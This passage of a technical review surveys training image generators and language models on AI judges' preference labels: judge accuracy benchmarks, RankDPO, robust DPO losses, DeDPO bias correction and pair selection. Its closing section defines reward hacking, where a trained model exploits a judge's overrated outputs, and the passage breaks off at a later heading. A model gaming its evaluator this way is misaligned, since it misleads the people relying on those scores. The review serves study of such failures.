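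A judge's accuracy predicted the quality of the generator trained on its labels for safety, but not for alignment. On safety, the generators rank in the same order as their judges' accuracies in the first table, except that the one trained on Gemini Ultra's labels did better than that judge's accuracy would suggest. On alignment, the generator trained on GPT-4o's labels ranked second, although GPT-4o had the second-lowest accuracy. The six judges' accuracies spanned 59 points on safety and only 14 on alignment, so accuracy may predict generator quality only when judges differ widely in accuracy.

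### Judges on newer images

GPT-4o and other judges from its time are now old, and the images they judged came from much weaker generators than today's. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs from newer generators, including GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. Its text-to-image test has 1,000 pairs, some with both images from the same generator. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and each verdict counted separately, so a judge that always chose the first image would score 50%.

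| Judge | All pairs | Same generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% | 61.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open VLM) | 64.1% | 59.1% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | – | – |
| HPSv3 (scoring model) | 60.2% | – | – |
| PickScore (scoring model) | 58.6% | – | – |
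| HPS v2 (scoring model) | 54.7% | – | – |
| ImageReward (scoring model) | 54.0% | – | – |
| CLIPScore (no preference training) | 51.0% | – | – |

The best VLMs now clearly beat the scoring models, but training on human choices still helps a network of a given size. For example, HPSv3 builds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored only 50.4% when Hu and colleagues prompted it directly. However, much of the scoring models' training data consists of images from older generators, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this makes the models less reliable on images from newer ones.

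*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports the accuracy of the scoring model HPSv3 and of Gemini 3.1 Pro on two sets of pairs. On the test set of HPDv3, the dataset released with HPSv3, HPSv3 was right on 76.9% of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 76.6%. On the pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2, HPSv3 fell to 60.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.1%.

People agreed with each other on 95.3% of the text-to-image pairs, but comparing that figure with the judges' scores exaggerates the judges' weakness. Hu and colleagues first had nine VLMs judge each pair in both orders, and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. They then removed pairs on which the human raters disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. The remaining pairs are therefore unusually hard for VLMs and easy for people. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the nine VLMs, so the selection may also have lowered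 their scores relative to Gemini 3 Pro's.

The five VLMs with results broken down by image source all scored 5 to 12 points lower when both images came from the same generator than when they came from different ones. This matters for training because developers often draw both images from the generator they are tuning. Taking a majority vote over nine verdicts raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models tested by only about one point across all the benchmark's tasks, and did not improve Qwen3-VL's accuracy.

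Image order still biases newer VLMs. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports gaps of 30 to 35 points between forward and reversed order. Giving the judges criteria that a VLM wrote without examples narrowed the gap to 28 to 32 points, and criteria guided by a few human-labelled pairs narrowed it to 9 or 10. Criteria also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 75.1% to 78.9%. Most benchmarks measure agreement with an overall preference, and *Omni-Reward* (2025) points out that they lack a common way to test judges against a specific written criterion.

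### What people and VLMs look for

Two judges can prefer the same images for different reasons. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare images from 14 open generators. The researchers rated each pair overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and the presence of the requested objects. VLMs answered the same questions.

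GPT-4o's and PickScore's scores correlated about equally well with people's overall ratings, at 0.46 and 0.50. Their Cohen's kappa scores were only 0.18 and 0.16, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Part of the disagreement may come from the raters, since only one person rated each pair.

People's overall ratings were strongly related to every attribute except the presence of the requested objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings depended heavily on whether those objects were present, and depended less on style or artifacts than people's did. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes were only weakly correlated with each other, whereas people's were often correlated. Labels from a judge like Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably push a generator to include every requested object, even when doing so worsens things people care about more.

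The VLMs were especially poor at judging anatomy. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered 3D human bodies, half of them with impossible joint positions, and asked whether each was anatomically correct. A person was right 78.2% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0% and GPT-4o 51.6%. The VLMs often rejected possible but energetic poses, such as someone kicking a football. Training a smaller VLM on the task raised its accuracy to only 57.6%. A similar approach worked better for judging whether objects were left, right, above or below one another, bringing accuracy to 91.2%, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 99% for a person.

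If a judge cannot recognise malformed bodies, its labels do not reliably train the generator to avoid them. Its label is close to random when two images differ only in anatomy, and depends on style or objects when those differ too. These results concern 2024 models, and newer VLMs may do better.

### Training on a VLM's labels

Wu and colleagues built VisionPrefer, a dataset of 1.2 million preferences labelled by GPT-4V. Randomly chosen generators produced four images for each of 179,000 prompts. GPT-4V scored each image for prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness, and explained its scores. Wu and colleagues then ranked each prompt's images by average score. In a trial on human-labelled pairs, rankings based on these scores matched human preferences more often than rankings GPT-4V gave directly.

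Wu and colleagues first used the labels to train a scoring model, VP-Score. It differs from PickScore and HPS v2 in that its labels came from a VLM, yet it predicted human choices about as well:

| Scoring model | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| PickScore | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% |
| VP-Score | 66.3% | 79.4% | 67.1% |

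PickScore and HPS v2 each did best on the human-labelled dataset they were trained on. VP-Score had no such dataset, so its results on all three datasets are good evidence that a VLM's labels can replace human ones for training a scoring model that needs little compute.

Wu and colleagues trained separate versions of SD 1.5 on VisionPrefer and on three human-labelled datasets, using D3PO, a method related to Diffusion-DPO. Human raters judged the VisionPrefer version to be at least as good as each of the others in more than half of comparisons. Because this count includes ties, the VisionPrefer version could have lost more comparisons than it won. For example, 30% wins, 30% ties and 40% losses would count as "at least as good" in 60% of comparisons. The raters also saw only the three images per prompt that scoring models ranked highest out of 64, so the result partly reflects that selection.

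The benefit for safety is easier to see. Wu and colleagues trained generators to maximise different scoring models, then gave them unsafe prompts. A detector flagged 4.4% of the images from the generator trained with VP-Score, compared with 21.1% for HPS v2 and 22.3% for PickScore. VP-Score was trained on labels from GPT-4V, which had instructions to score harmlessness, while HPS v2 and PickScore learned only from general human preferences. The high rates for HPS v2 and PickScore are consistent with their poor safety results on MJ-Bench.

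*Auto-Rubric as Reward* gives some evidence that stronger VLMs make better teachers. At each training step, FLUX.1-dev generates two images, a VLM uses written criteria to choose one, and a reinforcement-learning update rewards the winner and penalises the loser. FLUX.1-dev's score on GenEval rose from 0.66 to 0.74 with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, 0.78 with GPT-5 and 0.80 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges rank in the same order by accuracy. Every judge used criteria, so these figures don't measure how much the criteria added.

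### Ranking images with five scoring models

Karthik and colleagues used scoring models instead of a VLM and compared four images at a time. They took 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and generated one image per prompt with each of four models: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-Medium), PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade. Five scoring models then rated the images: HPS v2.1, MPS, PickScore, VQAScore and ImageReward.

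The five scoring models use different numerical scales, so Karthik and colleagues count wins instead of averaging scores. Each image is compared with the three others under each of the five models, which makes 15 comparisons per image. An image that wins 12 of them gets a score $\phi$ of 0.8. Every scoring model therefore has the same influence, however widely its numbers vary. Karthik and colleagues rank the four images by $\phi$ and call the resulting dataset Syn-Pic.

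Generating Syn-Pic's images cost about $186 and labelling them less than $20. For Pick-a-Pic, Karthik and colleagues estimate $47,950 for the labels alone, at five cents for each of 959,000 comparisons. A developer who starts today does save money, but the saving depends on earlier human labelling. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so Syn-Pic's labels derive partly from the human labels they are supposed to replace.

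Their loss, RankDPO, applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to all six pairs among the four images and gives each pair a weight:

$$L=-\sum_{i\text{ above }j} w_{ij}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big[s(x^i)-s(x^j)\big]\Big)$$

$$w_{ij}=\big|2^{\phi_i}-2^{\phi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $s(x)$ is the change in noise error relative to the reference model, as before, and $\tau$ is the image's rank, where 1 is the best. The first factor grows with the gap between the two scores. The second gives more weight to pairs that include a highly ranked image.

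Suppose four images win 12, 9, 6 and 3 comparisons. RankDPO gives the pair of best and worst images about four times the weight of the top two, and about 28 times the weight of the bottom two. The bottom two have little effect on the loss as a pair, even though they are three wins apart, just like the top two. RankDPO uses the strength of a preference to multiply the loss and adds no target margin.

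RankDPO raised SDXL's GenEval score from 0.55 to 0.61 and SD3-Medium's from 0.70 to 0.74. It also raised SDXL's colour score on T2I-CompBench from 58.8 to 72.3. In a comparison on 450 long prompts, people preferred RankDPO's images to those from the original SDXL and from a version trained with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic.

On the same set of long prompts, Karthik and colleagues varied the labels, the images and the loss. A VLM answered questions about each image to measure how well it followed the prompt, and another automatic model rated visual quality from 0 to 1:

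| Training of SDXL | Prompt following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| DPO, Pick-a-Pic (human labels) | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | 76.56 | 0.78 |
| DPO, labels from HPS v2.1 | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| DPO, labels from all five scoring models | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, images from SDXL only | 78.40 | 0.74 |
| RankDPO, images from all four generators | 79.26 | 0.81 |

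Most of the improvement came from a single scoring model's labels. Using five scoring models instead of one added 0.8 points for prompt following, and the ranking loss added another 0.4. Random labels raised the score by 1.0 even though they contain no information about quality, so these smaller gains may not come from better labels or a better loss.

In the table, generators trained on AI labels beat those trained on human labels, but their training images also differed. Pick-a-Pic's images came from older generators, and Karthik and colleagues consider Syn-Pic's better images an important reason for its success. A fair test would have people and scoring models label the same pairs of images.

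The last two rows suggest that SDXL learned partly by imitating better images from the other three generators. When trained only on its own images, it followed prompts almost as well as it did with images from all four, but its visual quality improved little. SD3-Medium, one of the strongest of the four, had less to gain from the others' images, and its visual quality rose only from 0.67 to 0.68.

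Training took about 6 GPU-days, after 10 GPU-days of generating and labelling images, compared with 30 GPU-days for Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic.

*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2024) introduced Curriculum-DPO, which uses a ranking to decide when the generator sees each pair. A scoring model ranks several images for each prompt. Training starts with pairs far apart in the ranking, where the difference should be obvious, and gradually adds closer pairs. RankDPO instead gives close pairs little weight throughout training. Both approaches limit early damage from wrong labels on near-ties, but Curriculum-DPO ends by adding the closest pairs, which AI judges mislabel most often.

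### Real images as the preferred side

Better judges cannot fix a pair in which both images are poor. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, point to preferred images in Pick-a-Pic with unnatural colours or implausible details. Even with a correct label, training on such a pair raises the probability of an image with visible faults, and the pair contains no example of a good image.

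Chen, Deng and colleagues propose using real photographs as the preferred images. They start with the more colourful professional photographs in HPDv3. For each photograph, one model finds the most eye-catching region, and an older image generator, the inpainting version of SD 1.5, redraws it. The redrawn copy usually has worse texture or structure in that region, or fits the prompt less well. They discard copies in which the change is hardly visible. The original becomes the preferred image and the altered copy the rejected one, so no judge has to choose between them.

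Real photographs can differ greatly from the generator's images, which makes DPO less stable. The first stage of training therefore contrasts photographs with the generator's own images, using a loss that stops falling once the photograph's margin over the generated image is large enough. The second stage is ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the photographs and their altered copies.

With only 512 such pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium reached automatic scores comparable to those from conventional preference training. The method also improved generators that had already had preference training.

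The objection is strongest for pairs from weak generators. A generator can still learn from the difference between two poor images, much as Geng and colleagues found that language models can learn from pairs of mediocre answers, and RankDPO's results suggest that newer generators supply better examples. Real photographs also introduce biases. The colour filter favours vivid pictures, and professional photography is a poor guide to what people want from a cartoon or a diagram. One inpainting model makes all the altered copies, so the generator may learn to avoid that model's faults more than faults in general.

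### Use in released generators

Released image generators are clearer examples of DPO than of training on AI labels. Karthik and colleagues report that SD3-Medium had already gone through DPO on 3 million human preferences before they trained it on Syn-Pic, which was labeled by scoring models. Its GenEval score still rose, which shows that such labels can improve a generator even after a large amount of human feedback.

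Proteus 0.4, a 2024 model based on the Stable Diffusion family, may have been trained on an AI judge's labels. Parthasarathy and colleagues describe its training as including DPO on 10,000 pairs of AI-generated images, but this does not establish whether an AI judge chose the winner of each pair. The images in Pick-a-Pic are also AI-generated, and people labelled those.

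## Correcting a biased judge

Developers can combine human and AI labels by having an AI judge label every pair in a dataset, having people label a small random share of the pairs, and using the pairs with both labels to correct the judge. Most losses for unreliable labels instead use only the unreliable labels and assume that the errors are random.

### Losses for random errors

Label smoothing, the simplest of these methods, assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and gives every recorded winner a soft label of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1. In DPO, this is the conservative loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that it gives a biased result even when the errors are random and $\varepsilon$ is correct. Their alternative, rDPO, subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label:

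$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon},\qquad \ell=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\quad \ell'=-\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

A flipped label swaps $\ell$ and $\ell'$. If $\ell$ is the loss on the correct label and flips occur with probability $\varepsilon$, the numerator is on average

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell-\varepsilon\ell'\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell'-\varepsilon\ell\big]=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell$$

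Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves the loss on the correct label. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, rDPO is the cross-entropy loss with a target of 1.33 for the response recorded as the winner and −0.33 for the one recorded as the loser.

The table shows the reward difference each loss fits to two of the earlier examples. In the random case, 77% of the error-free labels favour answer A, and then 20% of all labels flip. In the biased case, 60% of people prefer A, but the judge gives A only 40% of the labels.

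| Loss ($\varepsilon=0.2$) | Random flips | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Label smoothing | 0.39 | −0.24 |
| rDPO | 1.21 | −0.69 |
| DPO on error-free labels | 1.21 | 0.41 |

Flipped labels make the difference too small, and label smoothing shrinks it further. rDPO recovers the correct difference when the errors are random, but it strengthens the wrong preference when the judge is biased.

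The correction also needs more data, by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 25 when 40% of the labels are wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues tested that error rate on film reviews, using 10,000 pairs and a sentiment classifier with a maximum score of 1. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO trained on correct labels. On the noisy labels, plain DPO averaged 0.88 and label smoothing averaged 0.83.

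Liu and colleagues describe worst-case variants of DPO, which train against the most harmful change to the preferences within a set limit instead of estimating an error rate. This protects the generator from relying too heavily on a few wrong labels, but the limit is measured from the judge's labels and does not show which way people's preferences differ from them.

Another approach is to decide separately how far to trust each label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and model the probability of its recorded label as

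$$w\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 removes the pair's influence, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the generator. A penalty keeps a pair's weight at exactly 1 unless the generator clearly contradicts the label.

They tested the method, RW-DPO, on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A reward model compared each trained generator with one trained by plain DPO on the labels before any flips, so 50% means equally good:

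| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also beat plain DPO when no labels were flipped, at 53.8% and 52.8%, so their advantage does not come only from finding flipped labels. RW-DPO's corrections were better targeted, with between 26% and 51% of its total correction applied to flipped pairs, while PLC-DPO's share was no higher than chance.

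Any such method can find errors only with limited accuracy. Luo and colleagues calculate that, if flipped and correct labels are equally common, even someone who knew the true reward difference $\Delta$ would misclassify a single label with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$, or 23% when $|\Delta| = 1.2$.

Consistent bias is harder to correct because it can't be detected from the labels alone. A judge that favours long answers can produce the same labels as an unbiased judge serving people who like long answers. Luo and colleagues explain that errors correlated with a feature of the answers can pull the first DPO fit in the wrong direction, and RW-DPO then stays near that fit. In their simulations of such errors, the angle between the learned and true preferences was 0.57 for RW-DPO and 0.59 for plain DPO, compared with 0.15 for training on correct labels. Separating a judge's bias from people's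 preferences requires outside information, most directly a set of human labels.

### Subtracting the judge's error

Pham and colleagues use human labels in this way in DeDPO, a method for diffusion image generators. The judge labels all $N$ pairs, and people label $n$ of them. Let $\ell(\Delta,p)$ be the cross-entropy loss for a soft label $p$, with the reward difference $\Delta$ computed from noise errors as in Diffusion-DPO. If $p_i$ is the judge's label for a pair and $h_i$ is the human one, the loss is

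$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(\Delta_i,p_i)\;+\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\ell(\Delta_i,h_i)-\ell(\Delta_i,p_i)\big]$$

The first sum computes the loss on the judge's labels for every pair. For the pairs that people also labelled, the second sum subtracts the loss on the judge's labels and adds the loss on the human labels.

For a fixed generator, let $J$ be the expected loss on the judge's labels and $H$ the expected loss on human labels. The first average has expectation $J$. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of all pairs, the second has expectation $H-J$. Their sum then has expectation $H$, however bad the judge is, so the loss is unbiased. If people label only the pairs they find interesting, the second average estimates the judge's error on just those pairs, and the proof fails.

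Naive mixing, the usual alternative, trains on human labels where they exist and on the judge's labels elsewhere. In Pham and colleagues' version, the human and AI labels get equal total weight. If 60% of people and 40% of the judge's verdicts favour A on a set of similar pairs, the mixed labels average 50%, and the generator learns no preference. DeDPO starts with the judge's 40%, estimates from the human-labelled pairs that this is 20 points too low, and corrects it to 60%.

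An unbiased loss can still be noisy, because the correction comes from a small sample. A simpler task, estimating how often people prefer the first image of a pair, shows how the noise depends on the judge's accuracy. If people and the judge each choose the first image about half the time, and 1,250 of 5,000 pairs have human labels, a judge that agrees with people on 93% of pairs reduces the variance by 54% compared with using the human labels alone. At 83% agreement the reduction is 24%, and at 75% it is zero. A judge that chooses at random raises the variance by 75%. Pham and colleagues therefore do not claim that adding a judge can never do harm.

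The judge must also be independent of the human labels used to correct it. A judge trained on those labels will reproduce them, so the correction will be close to zero even though the judge is still wrong on other pairs.

### Targets below zero and above one

Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the terms for a human-labelled pair combine into one loss with a single target:

$$p_i+\frac{N}{n}\,(h_i-p_i)$$

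With 1,250 human-labelled pairs and 3,750 others, $N/n$ is 4. If the judge gives an image a 0.9 probability of winning and a person chooses the other image, the target is $0.9+4(0-0.9)=-2.7$. If the person agrees with the judge, the target is 1.3.

No probability can match a target of −2.7. The slope of the loss is $\sigma(\Delta)+2.7$, so training on this pair pushes the reward difference down with a weight of at least 2.7, however far it has already fallen. In plain DPO, the weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks toward zero. The loss on this pair has no lower bound, so training on it alone would never converge.

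Other pairs normally keep the generator from lowering the loss on a human-labelled pair without limit. For each human-labelled pair, with its target of −2.7, there are three similar pairs with only the judge's label and a target of 0.9 each. The four targets average 0, which matches the human label. This works only if the generator treats the four pairs alike. A generator flexible enough to memorise individual pairs could lower the loss without limit on the human-labelled ones while following the judge on the rest.

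Pham and colleagues' main theorem rules out this failure by assuming that every reward difference stays between $-M$ and $M$ and that the possible reward functions have limited complexity. If the developer knows how likely each pair is to receive a human label, the squared error of the fitted differences shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, even if the judge is biased. But the constant in front of $1/N$ can grow as the share of human labels falls, so the theorem does not show that 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels work as well as 5,000 human labels.

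In practice, Pham and colleagues fill half of each batch with human-labelled pairs and use a weight of 2 instead of 4, which makes the disputed pair's target −0.9. The loss is still unbiased, because human-labelled pairs appear twice as often with half the correction. The change matters more for larger pools. With 1,250 human labels among 100,000 pairs, the original formula would set the target at about −71. Smaller corrections make each update steadier, but the loss still has no finite minimum when the target is −0.9, so short training provides some of the protection. SD 1.5 trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or about 50 passes through the human-labelled pairs, and SDXL trained for only 100 steps.

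### DeDPO against naive mixing

The experiments used 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic and 5,000 from HPD v2. In each set, 1,250 pairs kept their human labels and Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM, labelled the other 3,750. It agreed with people on about 83% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93% of the HPD v2 pairs. These are the average scores on 1,632 test prompts after training on Pick-a-Pic:

| Labels | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPSv3 | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv3 |
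|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 4.99 | 22.57 | 6.53 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 AI, naive mixing | 21.71 | 5.07 | 22.61 | 6.71 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 5.19 | 22.83 | 6.99 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 5.15 | 22.84 | 7.01 |

DeDPO beat naive mixing and matched training on four times as many human labels. The standard deviation over 15 random seeds was below 0.02 for PickScore and about 0.07 for HPSv3, so most of the gains over naive mixing are clear. Results on a third measure, ImageReward, were less favourable. It was used to rank the images from five training methods on each prompt, and on SD 1.5 DeDPO came first on 22.4% of prompts, compared with 26.9% for training on the full set of human labels.

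On HPD v2, where the judge had less bias to correct, DeDPO's lead over naive mixing shrank to 0.02 or 0.03 in PickScore and to 0.03 or 0.08 in HPSv3. PickScore was also a poor measure of the value of human labels there, since SD 1.5 scored 21.61 whether it was trained on 1,250 human labels or 5,000.

Naive mixing also beat the 1,250 human labels alone, on 11 of the 12 scores across two datasets, two generators and three measures, so a biased judge can still add useful information when human labels are scarce. Lee and colleagues found no such benefit from combining human and AI labels for summaries, but they started with far more human labels.

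Very poor labels do harm, however. When Pham and colleagues replaced the judge's Pick-a-Pic labels with random ones that were right half the time, SD 1.5's PickScore fell to 21.65 with DeDPO and 21.56 with naive mixing, both below the 21.76 from human labels alone. This is what one would expect from the variance calculation. When the generator acted as its own judge, DeDPO gained only 0.05 over naive mixing, which is consistent with the need for an independent judge.

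About 20 people also compared images without knowing which method had produced them, judging around 800 pairs for each comparison. Leaving out ties, they preferred the first method this often:

| Comparison | Visual quality | General preference | Prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeDPO over naive mixing | 57.3% | 54.1% | 53.4% |
| 5,000 human labels over DeDPO | 53.7% | 54.0% | 51.0% |
| 5,000 human labels over naive mixing | 57.3% | 56.3% | 58.6% |

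DeDPO's advantage over naive mixing is statistically significant for visual quality and, narrowly, for general preference (the 95% interval is 50.4% to 57.7%). Overall, people slightly preferred the results of training on full human labels to those of DeDPO, a difference that PickScore and HPSv3 did not show. People did not compare DeDPO with training on the 1,250 human labels alone, so only automatic scores support the claim that the judge's labels helped.

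In the main experiment, Pham and colleagues used PickScore both to select the 5,000 highest-ranked pairs from each dataset and to grade the results. Every method trained on the same pairs, so the selection does not favour DeDPO directly, but it could produce data on which DeDPO works unusually well. They therefore repeated the comparison on 5,000 random pairs from Pick-a-Pic. DeDPO's PickScore lead over naive mixing fell from 0.20 to 0.06 on SD 1.5, and was only 0.01 on PixArt-Σ, a generator with a different architecture. DeDPO still led clearly on ImageReward, which was not used in the selection. ImageReward ranked DeDPO first on 28.7% of prompts for both generators, and naive mixing first on 23.1% for SD 1.5 and 22.2% for PixArt-Σ.

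### Human labels from a different source

DeDPO's proof requires the human-labelled pairs to come from the same population as the rest. Developers of language models often have human labels only for answers that older models wrote. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtract-and-add correction to DPO and reweight each human-labelled pair by

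$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_1|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_2|x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that wrote the human-labelled answers and $\pi_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the model that wrote the answers for the judge. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write each of the two answers, the pair counts four times. These ratios can become extreme for long answers because small differences per token multiply. In their experiments, Xia and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sources of pairs.

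The bound on the loss of reward has separate terms for the number of AI labels, the number of human labels and errors in the weights. The last two terms shrink as the judge agrees with people more often, because there is less to correct.

The judges in the experiments were deliberately biased towards the first answer, longer answers or answers the judge itself would be likely to write. They matched the target labels on 63% to 67% of pairs. The corrected methods improved on naive mixing and approached the results of training on correct labels alone. But the target labels came from models rather than people, with a sentiment classifier labelling film reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelling summaries and dialogue. The tests show that a few labels from one model can correct another model's bias, which may be easier than correcting a judge to match the preferences of a varied group of people.

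*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) combines a model of preferences with a reweighted correction from the observed labels. According to Liu and colleagues, the estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the right value if either the preference model or the model of how the answers were generated is correct. DeDPO has the same structure, but its judge does not have to be accurate, because a developer who picks the human-labelled pairs at random already knows the sampling probabilities. Pham and colleagues adapted Liu and colleagues' method to SD 1.5, where it reached a PickScore of 21.85 against DeDPO's 21.91. It took more than twice as long to train as DeDPO because it generates new images during training.

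### Choosing which pairs to label

Random sampling uses many human labels on pairs that the judge already gets right. DeDPO's theorem also holds when some pairs are more likely than others to be labelled by people, provided the correction for each pair is divided by its chance of being labelled. A developer could ask people to label half of the pairs on which two judges disagree and a tenth of the rest, with correction weights of 2 and 10. The loss would remain unbiased, and a larger share of the human labels would go to doubtful pairs. Pham and colleagues tested only random selection.

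Methods for choosing pairs usually look for those that reveal most about the reward. Liu and colleagues explain that under the Bradley-Terry model, these are pairs whose features differ widely and whose outcome is uncertain. A pair's information is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. This product is 0.25 when $\Delta = 0$ and 0.02 when $\Delta = 4$. They also describe methods that choose the rater together with the pair, since some people judge certain topics more reliably than others.

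Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, point out that selecting pairs can undo an earlier correction for a judge's bias. Suppose a judge favours longer answers on writing questions and shorter ones on coding questions, and these biases cancel out in the calibration sample. If the selected pairs then come mostly from writing questions, the judge's labels will favour longer answers again.

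The method, NAOD, chooses which pairs the judge labels, while people label a separate sample. It models the judge's log-odds as the human reward difference plus a bias term and estimates both together. When the better answer in a pair is also much longer, the judge's verdict is weak evidence of quality, because length could also explain it. NAOD therefore counts only the information about the reward that remains after allowing for the bias. With one quality feature, one bias feature and only the judge's labels, the fraction that remains is $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ measures how closely the two features move together in the chosen pairs. At $\rho=0.9$, this is only 19%. NAOD also prioritizes reducing errors in the reward that would change which answers a generator prefers.

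Du and colleagues tested this on archived human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, with 17 AI judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. They measured regret, which is how much the answer choices implied by the learned reward lose compared with those implied by a reward fitted to separate human data:

| How the judge's pairs were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
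|---|---|---|
| No AI labels | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most information, ignoring the bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD reduced regret by 29.1% compared with the same design without the allowance for bias. Choosing the most uncertain pairs was much worse than choosing at random. But NAOD's accuracy on human choices was only 0.05 points higher than that of random selection, and the experiment did not train a generator, so the practical benefit remains uncertain.

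Using NAOD also requires knowing what kind of bias to expect. Du and colleagues learned this from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels. They did not count these comparisons in the labelling budget. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, the design that ignored bias did better than NAOD when there were few earlier comparisons. The two were about equal with 960 earlier comparisons, and NAOD was ahead with 1,920. A developer with only a few hundred human labels may therefore do better with a simpler way of choosing pairs.

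## When the trained model exploits the judge

Corrections such as DeDPO estimate a judge's errors on a given set of outputs. Training then changes the outputs and favours those that the judge overrates, so the errors can grow even if the judge stays the same. Researchers call the result reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for images as reward scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. When human ratings cost too much, researchers substitute an independent measure, such as a scoring model not used in training.

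He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a stricter definition. If $R$ is what people want, $\tilde R$ is the judge's score and $J$ is a generator's average reward, the judge is hackable when

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some } \pi \text{ that maximises } J(\pi,\tilde R)$$

A generator that maximises the judge's score can end up worse than the reference model. Suppose people would rate a generator's outputs 60 before training, 70 halfway through and 65 at the end, while the judge's score rises throughout. The second half of training is reward hacking under the first definition but not the second, because the generator still ends up better than it started. A decline from the peak is also called over-optimisation.

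Small errors in the judge's scores are enough to cause this exploitation. Under a KL penalty, the best generator's odds of producing one output over another are the original model's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If people like two images equally but the judge scores one of them 0.3 higher, then with $\beta=0.1$ the odds of producing that image over the other grow by a factor of about 20.

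### Fixed pairs, fresh pairs and live scores

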